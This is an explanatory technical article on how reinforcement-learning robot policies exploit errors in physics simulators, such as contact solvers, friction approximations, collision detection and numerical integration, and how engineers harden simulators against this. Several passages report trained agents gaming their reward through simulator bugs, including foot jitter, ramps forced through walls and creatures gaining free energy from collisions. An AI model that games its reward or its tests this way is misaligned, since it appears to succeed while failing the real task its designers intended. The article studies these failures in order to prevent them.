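# Hardening physics simulators against exploitation in robotics reinforcement learning

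## Why trained robots find the errors in their simulators

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, a formula scores the outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the controller to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Roboticists use it to teach machines to walk, grasp, swim and fly. They usually run the trials in a physics simulator, a program that computes how a model of the robot would move, and then load the trained controller onto a real robot. No simulator matches reality exactly, and training favours any behaviour that scores well, even if it does so only because the simulator is wrong. A real robot that behaves this way may go nowhere, fall over or damage itself.

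The trained controller, called a policy, is usually a neural network that maps what the robot senses (joint angles, joint speeds, the tilt of the body) to commands. The reward is the number that the scoring formula gives at each time step, and an episode is one trial, from a starting pose to a time limit or a fall. The algorithm looks for a policy that maximizes the average total reward per episode. A humanoid running task in *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) is typical. Its reward adds forward speed, a term for staying upright weighted by 0.1, a term for facing forward and a term for height, then subtracts 0.002 times the squared size of the commands. An episode lasts 1,000 time steps but ends early if the torso drops below 0.74 m. The formula has no term for feet or steps, so the designer relies on the simulated physics to make running the best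 way to collect the reward.

### One pass of the simulation loop

Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, gives the figures for a current training set-up: a simulated humanoid, 1.91 m tall and weighing 69 kg, whose policy controls 11 joints. Fifty times per simulated second the policy reads the robot's state and outputs a target angle for each joint. A PD controller then turns each target into a motor torque. In its textbook form the rule is

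torque = k_p × (target angle − actual angle) − k_d × joint speed,

so the joint behaves like a spring pulling towards the target, with a damper that resists motion.

From here the physics engine takes over. This is the part of the simulator that computes how bodies move and collide; MuJoCo and PhysX are two widely used ones. Bora's engine advances in time steps of 5 milliseconds, four for each command. In every time step it looks for bodies that touch or overlap, and a routine called the contact solver computes the forces between them. The engine combines those forces with gravity and the motor torques to get accelerations, and then integrates, which in a simple scheme means

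new velocity = velocity + h × acceleration,
new position = position + h × new velocity,

where h is the time step. The result is the new state. The reward formula scores it, the policy reads it, and the loop starts again. At no point does a measurement from a real robot enter.

Simulation is attractive because it produces large amounts of training data. Bora ran 2,048 copies of the humanoid at once on one laptop graphics card, collecting 24 policy steps from each copy per training iteration, for about 13,500 iterations. The total was about 660 million steps, or roughly five months of continuous motion for a single robot. Simulating thousands of robots at once is now routine, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) credits it with much of the recent progress in legged locomotion and agile flight.

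Training on hardware is slower than training in simulation, and the hardware breaks. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) note in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* that real experiments take experts' time and wear down equipment. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a small four-legged robot designed to survive learning on hardware. Even so, its feet developed holes, a leg broke during an experiment, and dust from the wooden floor gradually changed the friction under it. The robot did learn to walk in about an hour of real experience. But the same team also trained 2,304 policies in simulation, each for the equivalent of 13 hours, which would have taken more than three years on one physical robot.

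### What counts as a simulator exploit

A simulator exploit is behaviour that earns reward through simulated motion that would not occur in the real world. In early experiments with the Open Ant, some policies jittered the robot's feet very rapidly, which carried the body forward in the simulator and earned a high reward. The same commands did not produce this motion on the physical robot. The reward was for forward progress, as the designers intended, but the policies earned it on a simulated floor that did not behave like a real one.

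People often confuse exploits with badly specified rewards, which produce motion that is physically possible but not what the designer intended. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such anecdotes, includes an example from Batra and colleagues. Batra's team used an algorithm that searches for many different gaits instead of one best gait, and sorted the gaits by the share of time each foot spent on the ground. Humanoid tasks normally end the episode when the torso drops too low, but the team removed that cutoff to see what would emerge. They had assumed that a value of zero for both feet was impossible, since a walker has to put its feet somewhere. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to propel itself along the ground with its hips, torso and hands in the air, with foot contact close to zero.

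Dharna and colleagues classify this as a weakness of the environment, specifically the exploitation of bugs in a physics engine. That seems wrong, or at least unsupported. The motion as described does not require an error in the physics, because a real machine with strong enough hips could scoot across a floor in much the same way. Simulated friction may have made the slide easier than it would be in a laboratory, but the motion does not depend on that. By contrast, the hide-and-seek agents in the same collection pushed ramps straight through the walls of their arena, which a real machine could not do however strong it was.

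Bora describes two less obvious failures of the same kind, both allowed by the physics, so a perfect simulator would not have prevented them. In the first, the reward had no term for the waist joint, and the humanoid held its waist twisted against the 45-degree stop on every step. Its logged reward and fall rate were both better than those of the corrected policy. In the second, a humanoid told to stand still crept forward because the tracking term still gave 85% of its full value at a drift of 0.2 m/s.

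One way to sort the cases is to imagine running the same policy in a simulator with no errors. If the policy would still earn its reward there, the fault lies in the reward or the task rules; otherwise, the policy was exploiting errors in the simulated physics. The two faults need different repairs. Better contact modelling stops only the jittering feet, and a height cutoff stops only the hip slide. Some writers use one label for both faults. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its term as satisfying the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, and includes simulator bugs, such as one that let a simulated walker hook its legs together and slide along the ground. It treats the simulator as part of the task specification, so a false assumption about physics is a specification error like any other. That is reasonable as a general account, but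 an engineer still needs to know whether to correct the physics or the reward and task rules.

Exploits can also be confused with the ordinary reality gap, the difference between simulated and real dynamics, sensing and actuation. That gap exists whether or not anyone trains a policy, whereas an exploit arises when training steers the policy toward an error in the simulator. The cheaper motors on the Open Ant, for instance, respond one time step late, and the simulation left out that delay. A real battery's voltage sags under load, as Aljalbout and colleagues note, so a real joint can deliver less torque than the simulated one. Both differences would also affect a controller written by hand.

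A disappointing result on hardware does not show that a policy was exploiting simulator errors. Lupu and colleagues took ten simulation-trained policies, spread across the range of simulated scores, and ran them on the robot without further training. All ten walked in the right direction, but the one that scored highest in simulation ranked sixth on the robot. Favourable simulator errors could have inflated its simulated score, or small mismatches between the simulator and the robot could have happened to hurt some gaits more than others. The test was not designed to separate these two explanations.

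### Why optimization selects errors

Suppose a policy π would earn a score J_real(π) on the real robot. The simulator gives it a score that is off by some amount:

J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + error(π).

Training uses only the return measured in simulation. A policy can rank highest because it would perform well on a real robot or because the simulator greatly overestimates its return, and the algorithm cannot distinguish the two cases.

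Even when a simulator's errors average out to zero, the highest-scoring gait tends to be overrated. Suppose three gaits would each reach 1.0 m/s in reality, and the simulator misjudges each one independently by +0.2 or −0.2 m/s with equal probability. Each gait's expected score is 1.0. But the highest of the three scores is 1.2 unless all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight, so the expected top score is 7/8 × 1.2 + 1/8 × 0.8 = 1.15. The expected top score rises as the search tries more gaits, and with ten it is almost 1.2.

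The general statement is that the expected maximum is at least the maximum of the expectations:

E[max J_sim(π)] ≥ max E[J_sim(π)],

where both maxima run over all policies and the expectation runs over the simulators one might have ended up with. The proof is short. Whatever the errors turn out to be, the top score is at least as high as the score of any policy named in advance, so its average is at least as high as that policy's average, and this holds for the best such policy too. If the errors average zero, the right-hand side is simply the best real score.

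Muratore and colleagues call the difference between the two sides the simulation optimization bias. In their version, the simulator's parameters (masses, friction coefficients, delays) are drawn at random, and the training score is an average over a finite number of draws. They use Jensen's inequality to show that the bias is never negative, even when the errors themselves are unbiased. Their true score is the average over the whole distribution of possible robots, so the theorem applies to a particular robot only to the extent that the robot resembles a draw from that distribution.

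The inflated score did no harm in the three-gait example because every gait was equally good. It does harm when the gaits differ in quality. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Gait | Real speed (m/s) | Simulator's error | Simulated speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 1.00 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Bound | 0.90 | −0.20 | 0.70 |
| Walk | 0.70 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| Crawl | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
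| Foot jitter | 0.05 | +1.00 | 1.05 |

This simulator's speed errors average to zero over the five gaits, and it underestimates the speed of every sensible gait. Training still selects the foot jitter, which reaches 1.05 m/s in simulation but only 0.05 m/s in reality.

For a single fixed simulator there is a sharper result that needs no averaging. The winner's simulated score is at least that of the policy that is best in reality. Rearranging the terms gives

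error(winner) − error(best) ≥ J_real(best) − J_real(winner).

The real performance lost by choosing the worse gait can be no larger than the amount by which the simulator's errors favour that gait over the better one. In the table, the choice loses 0.95 m/s and the errors differ by 1.25 m/s. The loss can also go unnoticed, because the underrated trot is never tested on the robot.

This argument does not establish how large the usable errors are. It also assumes that the search reaches the top score, whereas practical algorithms improve a policy in small steps and may never find the jitter, although stronger search makes finding it more likely. Krakovna and colleagues similarly argue that when a specification is flawed, a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss.

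Other optimization methods exploit simulator errors too. In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of simple blocks, using a genetic algorithm that kept and recombined the ones that swam, walked or jumped best. He warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find and use any bug that leaked energy, even round-off errors in the arithmetic. He also had to stop tall creatures from gaining speed by falling over, which was a flaw in the scoring rather than an error in the physics. *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, the video on his website, includes outtakes of creatures cheating in unexpected ways. His warning still applies to newer algorithms, because it depends only on there being an optimizer and an error that raises the score.

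### Average gaps and exploitable ones

Aljalbout and colleagues give formal definitions that help here. They write the dynamics part of the reality gap as

G_dyn = E[ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ].

T_sim and T_real are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state s and action a, in the simulator and in reality. D is any measure of how far apart two such distributions are, and the expectation runs over the states and actions that occur in the real system. A matching term covers the gap in sensing. The performance gap belongs to a particular policy and is the difference between its two scores:

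G_perf(π) = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |.

In the notation above, this is the absolute value of error(π). Without the sign, a policy that does unexpectedly well on hardware looks the same as one that fails. Aljalbout and colleagues also define the goal of transfer as making this gap small. That cannot be the whole goal, because a robot that stands still in both simulation and reality has almost no gap, so the gap means little without the robot's real-world score.

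The more serious problem is that G_dyn is an average, which can hide large errors in rare situations. Suppose the divergence is 0.01 in 99.9% of the situations a real robot meets and 10 in the remaining 0.1%. The average is about 0.02, which suggests an excellent simulator. But a policy that spends all its time in the bad 0.1% is subject to a divergence of 10, five hundred times the average, and if the error there happens to increase the reward, training will push the policy towards those situations. Situations that never occur in reality, such as a foot sunk several centimetres into solid concrete, don't count towards the average at all, however badly the engine simulates them.

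A soft robotic fish from ETH Zurich shows how a policy can leave the region where its model is accurate. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) fitted a lightweight fluid model to recordings of the fish swimming within a limited band of stroke frequencies. In the model, thrust grows with the square of the tail's speed, which is proportional to amplitude times frequency, so a wide, slow stroke and a tiny, fast flutter can produce the same thrust. A policy with direct control of the motor learned to use the flutter, which the recordings did not cover. Maloney and colleagues expected the flutter to fail on the real fish but qualified that expectation, so it is a probable exploit rather than a proven one.

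The same thing happens when a neural network replaces the physics engine. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, fine-tuned 18 copies of one such network, and all 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead. Policies trained in 13 of them still mostly failed to walk in a separate physics model. Only two of the 18 were also more accurate 100 steps ahead, so how far ahead the average error is measured also matters.

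In an ordinary physics engine, the errors a policy can exploit come mainly from three sources. Contact solvers replace the squashing, sticking and slipping of real surfaces with point contacts, simplified friction and spring-like forces. Numerical integration moves bodies in discrete time steps and can add energy that no motor supplied. Idealized motor models deliver torque instantly, without the delays and speed limits of a real motor. Before training, engineers choose engine settings that reduce these errors, and they fit the simulated robot to measurements of the real one. During training, they penalize violent or wasteful motion and vary masses, friction and delays from episode to episode. After training, they run the policy in a second physics engine, screen its movements automatically for physical impossibilities, and finally run it on the real robot.

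## Errors in simulated contact, friction and collision detection

A legged robot moves by pushing on the ground, so errors in the simulated contact force affect how it moves. To compute this force, the simulator first runs collision detection. For each pair of shapes that overlap or come close, this step returns the nearest points on the two surfaces, the direction that separates them (the contact normal), and a signed distance d, which is positive for a gap and negative for an overlap. The contact solver then uses these values to compute the forces.

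Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, write the velocity update as

v⁺ = v_free + G f h.

Here v_free is the velocity the contact points would have at the end of the step with no contact forces, f is the list of contact forces and h is the time step. The matrix G describes how a push at one contact changes the velocity at every other contact. It is needed because a push under a robot's left heel also moves its right toe.

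### The three laws of rigid contact

Real contact forces come from atoms that repel each other and from rough surfaces that catch and deform. No engine can simulate these processes at the scale of a robot, so engines impose rules that reproduce the visible effects. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) bases its comparison of simulators on three such rules.

The Signorini condition states that solid bodies do not pass through each other and that a surface can push but not pull. In the form a simulator uses,

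d + h v_n⁺ ≥ 0, f_n ≥ 0, f_n × (d + h v_n⁺) = 0,

where v_n⁺ is the speed of separation after the step and f_n is the force along the normal. The first expression predicts the gap at the end of the step. The product forces either the gap or the force to be zero, so a foot in the air feels nothing from the floor.

Coulomb's law limits friction to a fixed multiple of the normal force:

|f_t| ≤ μ f_n,

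where f_t is the friction force along the surface and μ is the friction coefficient. Drawn in three dimensions, the allowed forces fill a cone that stands on the contact point.

The maximum dissipation principle fixes the direction of friction. When a contact slides, friction takes as much energy out of the motion as the cone allows, so it points straight against the sliding velocity v_t⁺ at full strength:

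f_t = −μ f_n v_t⁺ / |v_t⁺|.

### Why engines give up one of the laws

At the end of each simulation step, every contact is sticking, sliding or separating. The solver cannot determine which in advance because the outcome depends on the velocity after the step, which depends on the forces at all the other contacts. A humanoid with four contact points under each foot has 3⁸ = 6,561 possible combinations of contact states. Practical solvers avoid trying each combination, but the problem remains non-convex, and Beker and colleagues note that no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known.

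A contact problem may not have a single solution. A box resting on four corners can divide its weight among them in infinitely many ways, all of which produce the same motion. With friction, even the motion can be ambiguous, and in 1895 the mathematician Paul Painlevé described configurations in which the continuous-time laws have no solution. An engine that simulates thousands of robots has to return an answer at every step, so most engines solve an easier problem.

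| Contact model | What it gives up | Typical error | Engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear complementarity | The round friction cone, and with it the exact direction of friction | Grip depends on direction | PhysX, ODE, DART |
| Cone complementarity, usually softened | The Signorini condition | Sliding bodies hover; softened contacts sink and creep | MuJoCo, Drake |
| RaiSim's own model | Maximum dissipation | Friction does not point straight against sliding | RaiSim |
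| Full nonlinear problem | None of the three laws | None from the laws, but the solver may not converge | Dojo, Simple, Kamino |

The engines in the last column are approximate matches, since each one customizes its contact routine. The solver also adds errors. Many engines sweep through the contacts one at a time, adjusting each force while holding the others fixed, and stop after a set number of sweeps. When Le Lidec and colleagues stacked a 1,000 kg cube on a 1 g cube, the methods that work contact by contact failed to satisfy the contact laws. That mass ratio is unrealistic for a robot, but accuracy improved steadily as the two masses came closer together, so a heavy torso on light feet produces a milder form of the same error.

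### Removing an overlap

Bodies move in jumps, so they will sometimes overlap at the end of a step. The speed at which the engine separates them matters a great deal. Suppose a box overlaps the floor by 20 mm and the time step is 4 ms. The Signorini condition, applied literally, demands that the overlap be gone by the end of the step:

v_n⁺ ≥ 0.020 m / 0.004 s = 5 m/s.

If the box keeps that speed, it rises to v²/2g = 25/19.6 ≈ 1.3 m. A 1 kg box has gained 12.5 joules, and no motor supplied them. (The SimuGuard audit, which belongs with the automatic checks, looked at objects ejected from contacts.)

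Beker and colleagues warn that removing the overlap in one step can produce large corrective velocities and jitter. Engines have several ways to avoid this. ODE and Bullet let the user choose what fraction of the overlap to remove per step. At one fifth, the box is moving at 1 m/s after the first step, which would carry it up about 5 cm. PhysX treats contact as hard and tries to remove the overlap within the step, but the user can cap the depenetration velocity. A cap of 1 m/s would also limit the rise to about 5 cm, and the overlap would take five steps to clear. Some engines correct the position separately and discard the corrective speed afterwards.

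MuJoCo treats contact as soft. Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, describe its behaviour against a fixed floor by an approximate equation for the overlap r:

r̈ ≈ −b ṙ − k r.

This is a spring of stiffness k with a damper b, both scaled by mass. MuJoCo's default k is reportedly between 2,000 and 2,500. With k = 2,500 and the reported damping, the box with the 20 mm overlap would move out of the floor at a peak speed of about 0.36 m/s, slowing as it neared the surface. After 25 time steps (a tenth of a second), about 1 mm of overlap would remain. The box would not be thrown, but it would spend that time inside a floor that should be solid.

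Sources disagree about which engines count as "hard" and which as "soft". *From Compliant to Rigid Contact Simulation* (Carpentier, Le Lidec and Montaut, 2024) lists PhysX as hard and MuJoCo as soft, while *Dojo* (Howell, Le Cleac'h and colleagues, 2022) lists both as soft. One likely reason is that PhysX aims for rigid contact but uses an iterative solver, which leaves some overlap between bodies whenever it stops early. For finding exploits, it is more useful to know how fast the engine pushes bodies apart and how deep they can sink into each other than how the engine is labelled.

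#### How a policy gets paid for fast corrections

When the engine corrects overlaps quickly, a policy can gain speed by creating them. A foot that comes down at 1 m/s travels 4 mm in a 4 ms step. If the engine detects the floor only after that step, the foot may be 4 mm deep, and removing the overlap in the next step requires an upward speed of 1 m/s. The foot then leaves as fast as it arrived, whereas a real rubber foot would lose much of its speed. Larger overlaps push the bodies apart faster, and a policy can produce them by driving two parts of the robot together faster than the solver can keep them apart.

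Simulated creatures evolved to exploit collision errors decades ago. Some of Karl Sims's block creatures exploited a fault in collision handling to gain free energy by clapping body parts together. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts this case and a similar one, in which the time steps were coarse enough for creatures to enter the floor before the engine registered a collision. The floor then pushed them out, and evolution favoured creatures that vibrated against it to get pushed repeatedly. Both cases show that a blind search can find such errors and build a gait on them, but they come from evolutionary search in older simulators, so they are weak evidence of how common such errors are in modern engines.

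#### How a policy gets paid for soft floors

Soft contact gives away less energy but lets bodies occupy the same space. In the spring equation, with critical damping and gravity ignored, a foot that lands at speed v sinks to a depth of

v / (e √k),

where e ≈ 2.72. At k = 2,500 and 1 m/s that is about 7 mm. Parmar and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated 10 cm cube thrown onto the ground. Its deepest overlap averaged 12 mm at k = 2,500, 26 mm at k = 300 and 40 mm at k = 100. Real objects of this kind often deform too little for the eye to see.

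A simulated floor that sinks by a centimetre cushions every landing, so a policy can stamp at speeds that would damage a real foot, and a penalty on contact force will be too small. A soft wall also lets a hand or an object reach slightly into space that a real wall would block, which is enough to earn reward in a task with tight clearances.

When Howell and colleagues introduced the Dojo engine in 2022, they compared it with MuJoCo by dropping a simulated Atlas humanoid onto a flat floor and measuring how far its feet sank. In MuJoCo, the feet sank 28 mm at a time step of 0.01 s and 46 mm at 0.001 s, and the simulation failed at 0.1 s. In Dojo, which solves the full nonlinear problem, the feet stayed a tiny fraction of a millimetre above the floor at all three time steps. Penetration in MuJoCo increased at the smaller step, and shrinking the step does not by itself stiffen a contact that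 is modelled as soft.

Dojo's developers made this comparison of their own engine with MuJoCo four years ago. MuJoCo's contact stiffness is adjustable, so the figures describe one configuration rather than a limit. Howell and colleagues reply that stiffening MuJoCo's contacts makes its optimization problem progressively harder to solve. Dojo's accuracy also reduced its speed. It simulated one Atlas robot in real time, at 65 steps per second, whereas Bora's laptop ran 2,048 humanoids at once. The 2022 version of Dojo also handled only points, spheres and capsules against flat surfaces.

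Beker and colleagues call the softened models the default choice for reinforcement learning because of their speed, but recommend the full laws for grasping and in-hand manipulation. The choice may be getting less stark, because Kamino, an engine released in 2026, runs a solver for the full laws on many simulations at once on a graphics card. However, methods of this type are not guaranteed to converge in general.

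### Friction that depends on direction

The linear models replace the round friction cone with a pyramid, usually one with four sides. MuJoCo also uses a pyramid unless the user selects the round cone. There are two common ways to build the pyramid, and their errors have opposite signs. Le Lidec and colleagues describe a pyramid that limits friction along each of two axes separately:

|f_x| ≤ μ f_n and |f_y| ≤ μ f_n.

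Along an axis the limit is correct. Along the diagonal both components can reach μ f_n together, and their combined size is √2 μ f_n, which is 41% too high. The version in the tutorial by Beker and colleagues limits the sum instead:

|f_x| + |f_y| ≤ μ f_n.

On the diagonal each component now gets half the total, and the combined size is μ f_n / √2, which is 29% too low.

With μ = 0.5, a real block on a slope starts to slide at about 27 degrees. If the slope runs along the diagonal of the first pyramid, the simulated block sticks until about 35 degrees. With the second pyramid, it slides at about 19 degrees. Adding sides reduces the error but gives the solver more work. With eight sides, the worst-case error falls to about 8%, too high or too low.

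The friction pyramid also deflects sliding objects. Under the maximum dissipation principle, friction is the allowed force that removes the most energy. On a pyramid that force usually lies at a corner, so it doesn't point directly against the motion. Howell and colleagues slid a box across a floor in MuJoCo and Dojo, and with four-sided friction pyramids it drifted sideways in both. With round cones it went straight, apart from a slight rotation in MuJoCo.

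A policy rewarded for speed or sharp turns can exploit the overestimated friction. With μ = 0.6, friction on level ground can accelerate a real runner at no more than μg = 5.9 m/s², but the first pyramid allows 8.3 m/s² along its diagonals. A policy that learned to push off in those directions would look unusually agile in simulation and slip on the real floor. This is an inference from the geometry, since the documented result covers only the drift of passive boxes.

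### Hovering and creeping

MuJoCo and Drake relax the Signorini condition. In the version with a round cone and no softening, a sliding contact obeys

v_n⁺ + d/h = μ |v_t⁺|,

so it separates in proportion to how fast it slides, until it hovers at a height of h μ |v_t⁺|. A foot that slides at 1 m/s with μ = 0.8 and a 5 ms time step would float 4 mm above the floor and still receive friction from it. On the way up the normal force does work on the foot, which a rigid floor at rest cannot do. Le Lidec and colleagues gave a cube a sideways push under this model, and it began to bounce as it slid. Its energy also departed clearly from the exact solution.

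This error adds no lift to a motionless contact, and it shrinks as the time step does. Foot jitter like the Open Ant's would be well suited to exploiting it, because the feet slide briefly many times a second and could gain a little lift each time. Le Lidec and colleagues say that roboticists still disagree about whether the artifact is serious enough to rule the model out.

In their quadruped test, a planning controller drove a simulated Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, under each contact model. On flat ground with μ = 0.9, the feet mostly stuck, and the choice of model hardly changed the robot's speed. On bumpy ground with μ = 0.3, the feet slipped, and the speeds under RaiSim's model and the relaxed cone model differed considerably from the speed under the full laws. The full-law solver sometimes ran out of iterations there. The controller was not a learned policy, and the team used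 its own reimplementations of the solvers, so the test shows sensitivity to the contact model rather than exploitation of a simulator. Still, training could steer a policy towards the slippery contacts on which the models disagree.

RaiSim's model restores the Signorini condition but lets friction point slightly off the line of motion. In the cube tests it dissipated too little energy, so sliding bodies moved too fast. Carpentier and colleagues still credit the model with much of the success of learned quadruped locomotion in difficult terrain, so a contact law with a known error can still produce policies that work on hardware.

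Creep comes from the softening that MuJoCo and similar engines add to make the solution unique. Softened friction needs a little motion before it can resist, so it supplies no sideways force at zero velocity and zero acceleration. Beker and colleagues give the example of a pen held between two fingers, which slips slowly downwards however hard the fingers squeeze. Creep is usually a handicap for a grasping policy, but a policy rewarded for displacement can exploit it. The robot can lean against an object that real friction would hold in place and collect reward as the object creeps towards its target.

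### Errors in the collision shapes

All of these laws take the contact points and normals as given. Standard collision algorithms work on convex shapes, which have no dents or holes, so engineers usually break a complicated object into convex pieces before training. Coarse pieces fill in the object's hollows. For example, a mug wrapped in a single convex shape has no opening and no gap behind its handle, so a gripper can lift it by pressing on what should be empty air. A policy that learns this grasp will get full reward in simulation but fail to grip a real mug.

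Sharp edges cause errors even when the shape is right, because a small movement can switch the contact normal from one face to another. A foot on the edge of a step may then be pushed forward instead of upward. A better contact solver cannot correct a wrong normal. Kenny Erleben compared eight methods of generating contact points from meshes, and according to Beker and colleagues, none gave correct contacts in every test.

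Thin walls fail in a different way. Most engines check for overlap only at the end of each step, so a fast body can be on one side of a wall at one check and on the other side at the next. With a 5 ms step, a ball 30 mm across can jump a 10 mm wall without ever touching it if it moves faster than

(30 mm + 10 mm) / 5 ms = 8 m/s.

A ball can pass through a wall at half the speed it would need to move from one side to the other in a single time step without ever overlapping the wall. When the two overlap, the engine typically separates them by the shortest route. Once the ball's centre has passed the middle of the wall, that route is out of the far side, so the engine pushes the ball through. Some engines can catch such crossings by sweeping a shape along its whole path, which takes more computation.

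Slow bodies can also get through if pushed hard enough, because a softened contact sinks in proportion to the force on it. This probably explains the best-known case. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight, and the seekers had learned to use ramps to climb over the hiders' walls. The hiders found that they could remove the ramps from the game by forcing them through the outer walls of the arena. The seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launch themselves upwards. Both tricks were rewarded only because they helped to win the game, so the designers could not tell from the reward that the contact model had failed.

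### Simulated impacts against real ones

Finding out which engine is closest to reality requires comparing them with real motion, not just with each other. In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2022), Acosta, Yang and Posa tested Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet against recorded motion. They first fitted each engine's contact parameters to the data to make the comparison fair. For a cube tossed onto a table, the engines reproduced impacts with little bounce well but failed on bouncy ones. For Cassie, a two-legged robot landing from a jump, they captured the overall motion, but other differences between the robot and its model limited the accuracy.

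Carpentier and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion from such experimental comparisons, saying that simulators still fail to capture contact accurately. Both judgments can be right, depending on what the simulation is for. A fitted engine may be accurate enough for a policy that lands a jump in the ordinary way, despite the relaxations above. But people chose the tosses and landings, and a policy in training can explore contacts that no one thought to record, such as a foot striking the floor dozens of times a second or a limb wedged against the robot's own body.

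## Energy created by numerical integration

After the contact solver computes the forces, the engine converts them into motion, and this stage can create energy even when every force is correct. The engine calculates acceleration at one instant and holds it constant for a whole time step, although the true force changes as the bodies move. The error in each step is small, but it can have the same sign every time and add up over the 4,000 steps of a 20-second episode with a 5 ms time step.

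Aljalbout and colleagues describe the usual symptom as performance degrading over long tasks as small errors accumulate. A policy that exploits the error instead scores higher in simulation.

### A spring under different update rules

The standard test case is a mass on a frictionless spring, because its energy should never change. Let x be the displacement, v the velocity and w the natural frequency in radians per second, so that the acceleration is −w²x. Explicit Euler, the simplest rule, uses only values from the start of the step:

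new x = x + h v,
new v = v − h w² x.

Per unit mass, the energy is E = ½(v² + w²x²). Substituting the new values gives

new E = ½[(v − h w² x)² + w²(x + h v)²] = (1 + w²h²) E.

For an undamped mass on a spring, each explicit Euler step increases the energy, because the cross terms in the energy change cancel and the remaining terms are positive. In a plot of velocity v against wx, where w is the angular frequency and x is the displacement, the true motion is a circle. Explicit Euler moves along the tangent, so it always lands outside the circle.

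With w = 20 rad/s (about three swings a second) and h = 10 ms, the energy grows by 4% per step, or about 50-fold over the 100 steps in one second (1.04¹⁰⁰ ≈ 50). A 1 ms step slows the growth to about 49% per second. Frequency matters even more than step size. At 40 rad/s and 10 ms, the energy grows by a factor of 2.8 million in a second, so a policy can exploit this error most through very fast movements.

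Semi-implicit Euler changes one symbol, using the new velocity to update the position. According to MuJoCo's documentation, this is strictly better than the explicit rule and standard in physics simulation, and MuJoCo does not offer the explicit rule at all. The energy still varies, but a closely related quantity stays exactly constant from step to step:

Q = v² + w²x² − h w² x v.

The last term is never larger than whE, so Q lies between (2 − wh)E and (2 + wh)E. If wh is below 2, both bounds are positive, and a constant Q keeps the energy within a fixed range. The highest energy is at most (2 + wh)/(2 − wh) times the lowest, which is 1.22 times for the spring above. If wh is above 2, the lower bound is negative and no longer limits the energy, so the swing can grow without limit. At wh = 2.1, the swing nearly doubles every step.

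For a 5 ms step, the limit is 400 rad/s, or about 64 Hz. Legs do not swing that fast, but a PD controller acts as a spring with natural frequency w = √(k_p/I), where I is the joint's inertia. A gain of 20 N·m/rad on an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m² gives 447 rad/s, which is over the limit, though damping or extra inertia could change that.

Implicit Euler uses both the velocity and the acceleration from the end of the step. For an undamped spring with angular frequency w and step size h, it divides the energy by 1 + w²h² at each step, so it is stable at any step size but removes energy that the spring should keep. It also has to solve an equation for the new state. Fourth-order Runge-Kutta combines four evaluations of the acceleration per step.

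| Update rule | Energy after 1 s (should be 1) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 50 | Adds energy at every step size |
| Semi-implicit Euler | 0.82 to 1.22 | Unstable above wh = 2 |
| Implicit Euler | 0.02 | Damps real motion |
| Fourth-order Runge-Kutta | 0.9999 | Four force evaluations per step |

The artificial damping prevents a policy from exploiting energy created by the integrator. But if the damping absorbs every bounce, training doesn't reward the policy for learning to absorb bounces itself, and the policy may wobble on a robot that lacks the extra damping.

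The guarantee for semi-implicit Euler does not extend to forces that depend on velocity, such as those that arise when linked bodies rotate quickly. MuJoCo's documentation includes a complicated pendulum that diverges under the engine's semi-implicit integrator, loses energy under its most fully implicit one and conserves energy well under Runge-Kutta. Fast-spinning objects of uneven shape can also gain energy when the engine handles gyroscopic forces explicitly, and a policy that spins or throws objects could exploit that energy. MuJoCo now handles those forces implicitly for single free bodies under its implicit integrators, which mildly damps the bodies' tumbling.

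Even Runge-Kutta integration needs a short enough time step to keep energy errors small. In *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026) examined Acrobot, a common two-link pendulum benchmark. At the Gymnasium library's default step of 0.2 s, Acrobot's energy drifts by about 0.36%. This drift violated energy conservation more than a 30% error in a link's mass or length did. At 0.05 s, it fell to about four parts per million. They found no sign that the defect changes reported benchmark scores, so a measurable energy error does not necessarily mean that a policy is exploiting it.

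### When damping adds speed

A damper should only ever remove energy, but a simulated one can add it if the joint is light. Take a joint with velocity v and no torque except the damping torque −k_d v from its PD controller. If the engine computes this torque at the start of the step and holds it, then

new v = v − h (k_d/I) v = (1 − h k_d/I) v.

A real damped joint would slow down smoothly, but the simulated one does so only while h k_d/I is below 1. Between 1 and 2, it reverses direction at every step but still loses speed, and above 2 it reverses and speeds up. The torque opposes the motion at first, but the joint reverses partway through the step, and the same torque then accelerates it in the new direction.

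Suppose h = 2 ms, k_d = 0.02 N·m·s/rad and I = 0.00001 kg·m², roughly the inertia of a 10 g rod 5.5 cm long swinging about one end. Then

h k_d/I = 0.002 × 0.02 / 0.00001 = 4,

and each step multiplies the velocity by −3 and the kinetic energy by 9. A joint that starts at 0.01 rad/s reaches about 590 rad/s in ten steps, or 20 ms. A torque limit stops the growth but not the motion. With a motor that can deliver at most 0.18 N·m, the velocity ends up jumping back and forth by 36 rad/s at every step.

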